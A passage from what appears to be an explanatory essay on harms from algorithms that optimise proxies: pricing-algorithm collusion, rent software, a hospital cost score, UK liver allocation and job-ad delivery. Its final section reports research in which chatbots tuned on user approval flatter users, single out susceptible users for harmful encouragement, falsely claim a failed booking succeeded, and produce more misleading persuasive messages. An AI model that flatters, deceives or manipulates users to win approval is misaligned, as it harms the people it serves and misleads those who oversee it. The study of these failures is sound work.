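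| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

Suppose both programs have learned the rule "charge the high price if we both charged the same last time, and otherwise charge the low one". A seller who undercuts gains 0.0304 in that period. In the next period both charge the low price, and the seller earns 0.1146 less than it would have, before both return to the high price. With γ = 0.95, the discounted loss is 0.109, more than three times the gain, so the seller earns less overall by undercutting.

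With 15 prices, the learned strategies are messier and differ from run to run. To see how they worked, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their starting level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost more from the cut than it gained.

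After a small price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. We would expect this from a punishment, but it would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to the level where they had settled.

Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Without punishment, high prices may only mean that the programs have failed to learn a more profitable strategy, and a better program could undercut them. Punishment works only if sellers remember past prices and value future profit. Calvano and colleagues found that most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no such memory or gave future profit little weight. This is good evidence that many of the high prices in the full experiment depended on the threat of retaliation.

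### Too slow to matter?

The programs took between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle, with an average of 850,000 at a typical setting. If each period lasted five minutes, 850,000 periods would take about eight years, although prices began to rise well before the programs settled.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that collusion on this timescale is worthless to the seller. With γ = 0.95, everything earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1% of the total the program is designed to maximise. During those 165 periods, it picks nearly every price at random.

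The discount factor is arguably unrealistic. A seller who changed prices every five minutes and used γ = 0.95 would value a pound earned an hour later at 54p. Den Boer and colleagues therefore tried values much closer to 1. The profit index stayed fairly high with the original 15 prices, but in the two-price market the share of runs that ended in collusive strategies fell towards zero.

They also object to the index itself. The 15 prices lie mostly above the competitive level, so two sellers who picked among them at random for ever would earn 0.2799 each on average. That gives an index of 0.50 with no learning at all. If the prices were instead spread evenly around the competitive one, random choice would earn more than a fifth less than competition. The programs do end up well above 0.50, so learning adds something, but an index of 0.85 sounds more impressive than it is. (Calvano and colleagues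 did try extending the list of prices downwards, and the index fell but stayed above 60%.)

### Collusion or a failure to learn

In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues could identify exactly which strategies the programs had learned. About 43% of the 1,000 runs ended with both programs following the same stable strategy of punishing price cuts. But both charged the high price about 75% of the time, so some of the high prices must have had another cause.

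They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being stable. One seller charges the low price only after it has undercut its rival, and the other only after its rival has undercut it. If the first seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then raise it again, as they would if the cut were being punished. But the second seller could undercut the first without being punished. A price war followed by a recovery therefore doesn't prove that both sellers are deterred from cutting.

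The original experiment's results partly weaken this objection. In about half the runs at the main setting, neither program could have earned more by switching to a different strategy, and on average the programs fell only 0.2% short of the best they could do. These results show that the strategies were close to stable, but not that they involved punishment.

The design of the algorithm also matters. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the cell for the price it charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that also work out what the other prices would have earned and update those cells. According to den Boer and colleagues, this faster method led to competitive prices. The extra information reduced the harm here, whereas more capable programs did more harm in the simulated road traffic described earlier. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion*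 that the slower programs in the pricing study explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, adds that for collusion to arise, both sellers must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a simple alternative would earn more. Sellers would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronise so closely, and cartels are already illegal. The paper concludes that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where people use them to carry out a cartel or write them to collude.

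These criticisms convincingly challenge the idea that a shop could install untrained Q-learning and soon be colluding with its neighbour. They don't rule out collusion by faster methods, and den Boer and colleagues themselves think someone could certainly build a well-performing algorithm that learns to collude. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) derives conditions on the learned values under which high prices become permanent once the programs stop experimenting.

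### High prices from correlated experiments

Bandits, simple algorithms that shift towards whatever has worked best, can arrive at high prices without sellers punishing each other. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied competing sellers whose learning algorithms experiment with prices. These experiments can become correlated, so that the sellers tend to try high prices together and low prices together.

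Suppose a bandit facing the profits in the two-price table records only its own price and profit. If its rival's price is unrelated to its own, the high price earns an average of 0.228 and the low price 0.295, so the bandit learns to charge the low price. If the two sellers always happen to charge the same price, the high price earns 0.3375 and the low price 0.2229, so the bandit learns to charge the high one. In this example, the high price earns more on average when the sellers' prices match more than about 69% of the time.

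Two copies of the same algorithm could easily end up changing their prices together, since some bandit algorithms choose prices without any randomness. Each would then underestimate how many customers it could win by cutting its price.

This isn't collusion by the economists' definition, because either seller could raise its profit from 0.3375 to 0.3679 by undercutting the other, and neither has learned to retaliate. A rival with a better algorithm would break the arrangement, but while it lasts, customers pay the same high price a cartel would charge.

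### Algorithms against people

People also learn to keep prices high without talking about it. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) tested whether algorithms are worse by putting human players and Q-learning programs in the same market. Two or three sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller if its price was 4 or less. Two sellers each earn 120 a round if both charge 4, but only 30 if they compete the price down to 1.

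With two sellers, pairs of algorithms kept prices higher than pairs of people did, while a person and an algorithm set prices similar to those of two people. With three sellers, markets with one algorithm and two people were more competitive than markets with three people. Prices could rise again with more algorithms, sometimes above those in the all-human market, especially when the people were inexperienced.

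The algorithms had finished learning before they met any people, so they couldn't adapt to them. The most successful ones had learned the rule from the two-price example, which game theorists call "win-stay, lose-shift". Werner's market is simpler than that of Calvano and colleagues and far simpler than a real one, but Werner compares algorithms with human sellers, which the other simulations don't. That comparison matters because an algorithm that charges more than the competitive price might still charge no more than the manager it replaced. In Werner's experiment, algorithms charged more than people did when there were only two sellers and both used an algorithm.

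Werner also collects evidence on which pricing methods sellers use. Researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba have described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning. In a survey of pricing tools sold to merchants on platforms such as Amazon, 27% were described as using self-learning algorithms, while 44% used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations by the middle of 2017. One product, from the Danish company a2i Systems, uses a station's past sales, its competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather to set the price that should earn the most. Germany publishes detailed price data for every station in the country. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these data to study how the software affected competition. The *Journal of Political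 Economy* published a later version of the study in 2024.

No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They tracked how many times a day the price changed, how large the changes were and how quickly the station responded to a rival. If at least two of these shifted abruptly within eight weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

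Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having better managers. The researchers therefore relied on decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which should have little to do with conditions at any particular station. If a large share of a brand's stations adopted the software, headquarters had probably encouraged it.

Stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 12% on average. Adopters with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which suggests that the software raised margins by affecting competition. If it had only predicted demand better, those stations should have gained too.

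The most telling results come from places with exactly two stations:

| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | (baseline) |
| One of the two | none |
| Both | +3.4 cents a litre, nearly 30% |

On a 50-litre tank, 3.4 cents a litre is €1.70. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. The researchers take this delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned to avoid competing, since software that simply failed to compete would have raised margins at once.

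That reading is plausible, but the delay has other possible explanations. Managers might have taken a year to trust the software or to change its settings, and owners can set goals other than profit, such as keeping market share. Two rivals might also have bought the same product from the same supplier. The stations could not have been running the kind of Q-learning that Calvano and colleagues simulated, because that method needs hundreds of thousands of price changes, and a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only 7,300 in a year. The suppliers train their software on past data first, and its workings are secret.

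Assad and colleagues could not see who adopted the software, what the algorithms were or what strategies they followed, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any company they discuss. They have fairly strong evidence that the software raised margins when both rivals had it, but only indirect evidence that the programs learned to punish price cuts.

### Rent-setting software

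RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024. According to the complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and lease terms, and RealPage used it to train and run the software that advised them all.

The RealPage case lacks the two features that make the simulations disturbing. The simulated programs used only prices that anyone could see, whereas RealPage's software drew on its clients' confidential data. People also made the important decisions, because landlords chose to share the data and accept the recommendations. The Justice Department didn't need to show that an algorithm had discovered collusion by itself. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the settlement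 requires the company to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competing users' prices.

The parties announced the settlement in November 2025. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Its main terms are:

- The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
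- Its models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- Landlords who want the software to accept its recommendations automatically must turn that feature on themselves, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). The agreement lasts seven years but could end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported in May that a court had approved the agreement, although MLex's summary describes the approval as preliminary.

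Opinions differ on how much will change. The anti-monopoly lawyer Lee Hepner told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The simulations partly support his objection, since their algorithms learned to overcharge from public prices alone. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords that they could carry on mostly as before. In July 2026 the Justice Department negotiated a stricter decree with the property manager Willow Bridge. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp says this decree also stops landlords from exchanging certain information about competition.

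Ye says that algorithmic pricing has added $3.8 billion a year to American rents, which matches an estimate the White House Council of Economic Advisers published in December 2024. The figure is an economist's calculation that no court has tested. The software may also have benefits. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords who used it adjusted more quickly to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn.

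### What the law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) explain in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* that if algorithms learn to collude without any communication between the firms, nobody has broken the law.

Recent state laws make it easier to act against shared pricing software. In October 2025 New York passed a law against setting rents with algorithms that pool information from several landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans anyone from coercing another firm into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends.

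Neither law would obviously apply to two shops whose separate programs had each learned to keep prices high, because the shops would have shared no data and made no agreement. A judge could hardly order a shop to ignore its neighbour's prices, because responding to them is also how shops compete. Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators could demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they couldn't do with a human manager.

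### Who pays

Under the demand formula in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, 94% of potential customers buy from one of the two sellers at the competitive price of 1.47. At 1.78, only 83% buy, and they pay 21% more. Another 11% would have bought at the competitive price, which is already well above what the product costs to make.

Each seller wanted profit, made it the objective and earned 45% more profit than it would have under competition. In about half the runs, neither seller could have done better by changing its strategy. The harm to customers is therefore an externality rather than the result of a failed proxy.

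Customers normally rely on competition to protect them from a seller's pursuit of profit. A firm that overcharges loses business to a rival, so it keeps its price down even if it cares only about profit. That protection fails if the rival's program has learned that undercutting is unprofitable. A driver in a German town with two petrol stations can still compare their prices, but once both use pricing software, the cheaper one may charge a few cents more than it used to.

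## What happens when a measurable target stands in for need?

When a measurable target stands in for need, help goes to the people who score highest on the target, and others who need it just as much can miss out. This can happen even when the organisation that set the target wants to help. The pricing programs earned their owners more money, but a hospital that ranks patients by expected cost may overlook patients it wants to help.

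### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and follow-up to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software that scores patients to identify whom to enrol. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that affected millions of patients. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year. Sick people's care usually costs more, and insurers already record every bill, so cost looked like a sensible proxy for need.

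The software did well by its own measure, as Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. It did not use race as an input. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Hospitals automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

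The gap arose because American health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. Illness adds to spending only when it is treated. Suppose two patients have the same five conditions. One sees her doctors regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other has no car, misses appointments and will cost $9,000. If the programme takes everyone above $10,000, even a perfect forecast of cost will lead it to enrol the first patient and leave out the second.

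Obermeyer and colleagues calculated who would have qualified if equally sick patients had had an equal chance. They swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (These are shares of the places, and not, as people sometimes read them, the proportion of all Black patients who would get help.)

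The researchers then used the same records to train one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. With the new score, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

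The patients and the data stayed the same while the target changed, which is unusually good evidence that the objective caused the problem. The evidence only shows who got a place, because nobody followed the people who didn't to see how many became sicker for lack of a nurse's phone call. The number of recorded conditions was a much better proxy for need than cost, but it still misses illness in patients who never see a doctor and so never get a diagnosis.

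This describes a product as it stood before 2019. The researchers called it typical of the industry, but any particular score on sale today may work differently. A hospital can check by taking patients with the same score and comparing how ill they are, as the researchers did.

### Five years of benefit from a new liver

The UK has too few donated livers. At the end of March 2025, 781 people were on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages it. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre offered them to its patients according to estimated need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the national scheme that replaced this system for most patients. They used registry data to build separate models of survival on the waiting list and after a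 transplant, then simulated the allocation of livers among patients whose data had not been used to build them.

The scheme ranks compatible patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the list.

The calculation gives full weight to each day of life in the first five years and none to any day after that. According to the campaign site agediscrimination.info, it uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor.

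Two hypothetical patients illustrate what the limit does. A 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one. A 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one. The table shows how many years each would gain if the score counted survival over different periods.

| Period counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 |
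| 10 years | 7 | 9 |
| 14 years | 11 | 11 |
| 20 years | 17 | 11 |
| No limit | 32 | 11 |

The five-year limit excludes 30 of the 32 years that the younger patient would gain and seven of the older patient's 11. The older patient ranks first unless the limit is longer than 14 years. Later years are an unmeasured feature of the kind that the theorem on incomplete objectives describes, and in the ranking one more day within the limit outweighs any number of years beyond it.

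With a limit this short, nearly everyone who does well after a transplant gets the same credit for it, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. The 30-year-old in the example overtakes the 65-year-old only when she, too, has less than a year to live.

There is a case for treating the most urgent patient first. If the 65-year-old gets this liver and another arrives for the 30-year-old within three years, both live. But this argument depends on the second liver arriving before the 30-year-old is too ill to receive it, and it leaves out what the wait is like.

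### What the score did to younger patients

Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Younger and older patients had very different predicted benefits, even though they were equally ill on UKELD, the standard British measure of severity, which doctors calculate mainly from blood tests.

| Median prediction (days) | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
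|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups have almost the same expected survival after a transplant because the score counts no more than about 1,826 days for either. Nearly all of the difference in the score comes from the first row. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to qualify for the list (a UKELD below 49). Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very severe disease. The equivalent American and Eurotransplant schemes did not prioritise patients by age.

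The forecasts in the first row may also be wrong, which would add a prediction error to the problem with the objective. The researchers warned of biases in the waiting-list data. One could arise because a patient who receives a liver leaves the list, so nobody learns how long she would have lived without it. If doctors under the old system gave livers quickly to the sickest young people, the records of the young people who kept waiting would make waiting look safer than it was.

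Figures on actual waits are consistent with the Edinburgh model. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. According to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Palak Trivedi, a liver consultant in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The model supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients have to become much sicker than older ones before they get priority.

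Younger patients already waited longer before the scheme began in 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, and the gap has widened since. The score can have caused only the widening, and perhaps only part of it.

Seven patient groups collected accounts of these waits in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in people's thirties or forties. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and become too ill to work: "I wasn’t living; I was existing." Another, who received a transplant at 27, had secretly planned a suicide in case life got any worse. These accounts are good evidence of how much suffering a measure of survival leaves out, but weaker evidence against the formula. At least one patient was on a separate list for people whose symptoms are worse than their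 blood tests suggest, and the benefit score doesn't apply to that list. That patient's blood group also lengthened the wait.

### The health service's defence

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. The Edinburgh researchers partly agree. After the scheme began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and the death rate, previously higher among older patients, became equal across age groups. But an age gap in waiting times opened, and anyone who thinks this makes the scheme unfair to the young has to explain why it matters more than the earlier gap in deaths.

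The later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has since ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, so we can't tell from a simple before-and-after comparison how much the score contributed. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

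The five-year limit also has a practical defence. The patient groups acknowledge that the service lacked longer-term data when it designed the score. More data now exist, and the groups want the score to give more weight to years beyond the fifth. But if the limit were removed altogether, a 65-year-old might wait until it was too late, because they can rarely gain as many years as a 30-year-old. Laufer and colleagues would call the length of the period a value judgement, and here it determines whether younger or older patients wait longer.

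### Changes to the liver scheme by 2026

The service has adjusted the score several times without changing its basic form. It updated the statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. It also changed the calculation after noticing an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. (In September 2019 it had an ordinary malfunction as well, when an untested change altered which patients appeared in the rankings for eight days.)

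A formal review went further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to the review's draft report in September 2025, lists recommendations that the charity supports:

- The new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- It should rank patients by need, including quality of life as well as the risk of death.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool to calculate the score.

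The draft acknowledged that nobody has a well-tested way to measure quality of life in these patients. PSC Support also wanted individual centres to keep control of livers from donors who die after their hearts stop, which they allocate without an algorithm. Doctors have used those livers to compensate for the national score by helping patients it ranks low.

The review committee had finished by December 2025, when Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the work would move to implementation. Implementation may be slow, as PSC Support complained that the service had left previously agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, changed how many livers a centre could accept at once and the rules for splitting them, but not how the score treats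 age.

### A job advert that costs more to show to women

Online platforms auction advertising space. An advertiser sets a budget and describes an audience, and the platform's delivery algorithm decides who in that audience sees the advert. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested this process with an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They meant it to reach men and women equally, but about 20% more men than women saw it.

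The algorithm showed the job advert to fewer women than men because women cost more to reach. Lack of interest doesn't explain the gap, since women who saw the advert were more likely to click on it than men were. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research centre, many advertisers want to reach young women, particularly those aged 25 to 34. Their bids raise the price of showing this group any advert, including one for a job.

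Suppose a thousand views cost $5 if the viewers are men and $8 if they are women, and only 12,000 of the men's views are for sale. An advertiser has $100. An algorithm that buys as many views as possible spends $60 on all 12,000 views from men and the other $40 on 5,000 from women, so women account for 29% of the views. If the advertiser bought equal numbers instead, the $100 would cover about 7,700 views from each group, or 15,400 in total. That would be about a tenth fewer views overall, but 54% more from women.

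The buying rule uses only the price of each ad view, not anyone's gender, but the prices already reflect what other companies think women will buy. When a shop that wants to sell clothes to a 28-year-old woman bids up the price of showing her an ad, she becomes less likely to hear about an engineering job.

It is hard to say how much harm this does, because Lambrecht and Tucker did not measure how many jobs anyone missed. Missing one advert does a woman very little harm, but the same rule applies to every advert bought this way, so the losses could add up for women who look for work online.

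### Separating the platform's choice from the advertiser's

A job advert's audience may be skewed because the advertiser targeted men or because fewer women have the qualifications, so the skew alone doesn't prove that the platform is at fault. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for both possibilities by running adverts in pairs with the same targeting and budget. Each pair advertised jobs that needed the same qualifications at companies with different gender mixes, such as delivery jobs at one firm with mostly male drivers and another with many women.

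On Facebook, the adverts in a pair reached different proportions of women, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. Qualifications, which a company can use as a legal defence, could not explain the difference on Facebook. The price of women's attention could not explain it either, because it was the same for both adverts. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation therefore doesn't cover this skew, which most likely came from Facebook's own predictions of who would respond to which employer. The platform can reproduce an existing imbalance through its predictions as well as through its prices.

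Advertisers also contribute to discrimination. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) examines the pictures that employers choose for job ads. An employer who is not allowed to target men can still illustrate an ad with a photograph of men, and a delivery algorithm that optimises for likely clicks may show it mostly to men. It is then hard to say how much of the blame is the employer's.

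Regulators have nevertheless begun to hold platforms responsible for how they deliver adverts. In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of discrimination in housing adverts. The company agreed to build a system that narrows differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people who have seen a housing advert and those eligible to see it. It said it would extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by gender, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither finding is binding and the settlement sets no precedent, so they put pressure on Meta but don't establish what the law requires of other platforms.

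### Which deployers also failed

The hospitals wanted to find people who needed extra care, but they used cost as a proxy for need and selected healthier patients instead. Even an insurer that does care about cost gains little by enrolling patients in extra care if their bills will be high whatever anyone does. It would do better to predict the costs that good care can prevent.

The transplant service got part of what it wanted. If it aimed to stop people dying on the list, the score helped, at least at first, though that aim didn't account for the harm of long waits for younger patients. The score falls short if the service aimed to gain as many years of life as possible, because it ignores everything after the fifth year. The five-year limit leaves out part of the benefit rather than measuring the wrong thing, so changing the length of the period might correct much of the mistake.

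Whether the algorithm that placed the job advert served its deployer depends on which deployer one means. Lambrecht and Tucker wanted a balanced audience and didn't get one, because the cheapest views were a poor proxy for the views they wanted. The platform sold its advertising space efficiently, and the women who never saw the advert were an externality to it. An employer who didn't care about balance would have had no complaint either.

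Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, argue that companies that run harmful optimisation systems may lack the incentive or the means to correct them. The maker of the health-care score had both, since its customers wanted to find sick patients and its files already contained the data for a better target. The transplant service has the incentive, but it has been slow to make even the changes it has agreed to. Meta has the means to change its advert delivery system, and did so for housing adverts after the Justice Department sued it.

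## Does the same thing happen when chatbots are tuned on user approval?

Chatbots tuned on user approval can learn to flatter people, because people often give higher ratings to answers that take their side. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users. In experiments, flattering chatbots have made people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends. Lawsuits blame ChatGPT for much worse harms, including suicides, but these are still allegations.

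The language model behind a chatbot is complex, but the rule for choosing between versions of it can be very simple, such as keeping whichever version gets more thumbs-up, wins more side-by-side comparisons or brings more people back.

### How approval enters training and release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and each signal has a weight. As in a feed's ranking formula, changing the weights can put a flattering answer ahead of an honest one.

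User approval also counts when OpenAI decides whether to release a new version. The company gives the version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and "usage patterns". The company doesn't say how much weight each of these gets, or how much it matters if people come back every day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

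In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

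The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

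In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is another proxy, and an algorithm that optimises over a longer period may also gain by changing what users want. In its second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

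OpenAI's account is unusually open for a company describing its own mistake, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only that signal. Nobody measured how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to test how training on thumbs-up ratings could affect a chatbot. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round they collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones.

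In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds. In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving sensible advice to the other 98%.

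An invented example shows why training would favour this. Suppose that, of every 1,000 users, 980 give a thumbs-up to good advice 80% of the time and to encouragement 10% of the time. The other 20 give a thumbs-up to good advice 20% of the time and to encouragement 90% of the time.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
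| Encouragement for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouragement for the 20 only | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The third version wins, and almost all of its users would say it gives good advice. Standard tests can miss the problem too. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but it had a side effect in a travel-booking task where the booking tool always failed. The chatbot trained without this filter learned to say that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking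 whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

These experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose the kinds of feedback that would reward bad behaviour. The results show what training on approval can produce if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do so or whether any company's chatbot has learned to target them.

### Training to win customers, votes and followers

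In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when language models compete for an audience. They used two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on them and picked a favourite. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the comments. They then compared it with the original model on 1,024 new subjects for each task.

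The table gives results for the version trained on comments. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message was misleading.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
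| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the news story had reported at least 78. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in both models.

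Some of these increases are tiny. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, but that amounts to about four more in a thousand, and Qwen hardly sold any more than before. Its rise in false social media posts, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, is harder to dismiss. On the same task, however, Llama won more contests while its false posts became less common, so success doesn't always require deception. (The paper's abstract sets one model's gain in votes beside the other model's rise in disinformation, so it is safer to compare each model with itself.)

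El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people. The test doesn't show whether the misleading claims in particular appealed to them.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed can only rank posts that somebody has already written. In the debate over how much harm a simple algorithm can do, Dagon objected that a bandit choosing among three dull messages stays harmless because the hard part is inventing a harmful one. When a company tunes a chatbot on approval, the language model invents the messages. Nobody suggested that the booking assistant complain about the weather. Its wording varied at random, some variations earned better ratings, and training made them more common.

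A chatbot's reply can also draw on what the user has just revealed, and usually nobody else sees it. If a feed promotes a post that praises starvation, other people can report it or argue with it, but a chatbot's private reply with the same message may harm the user without anyone else noticing.

Williams and colleagues also found that harmful habits their models learned in one setting carried over to related ones. But a chatbot's owner, unlike a feed's owner, can instruct the model to write differently. OpenAI did this on the Sunday night, before it restored the old version.

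### What flattery does to people's judgement

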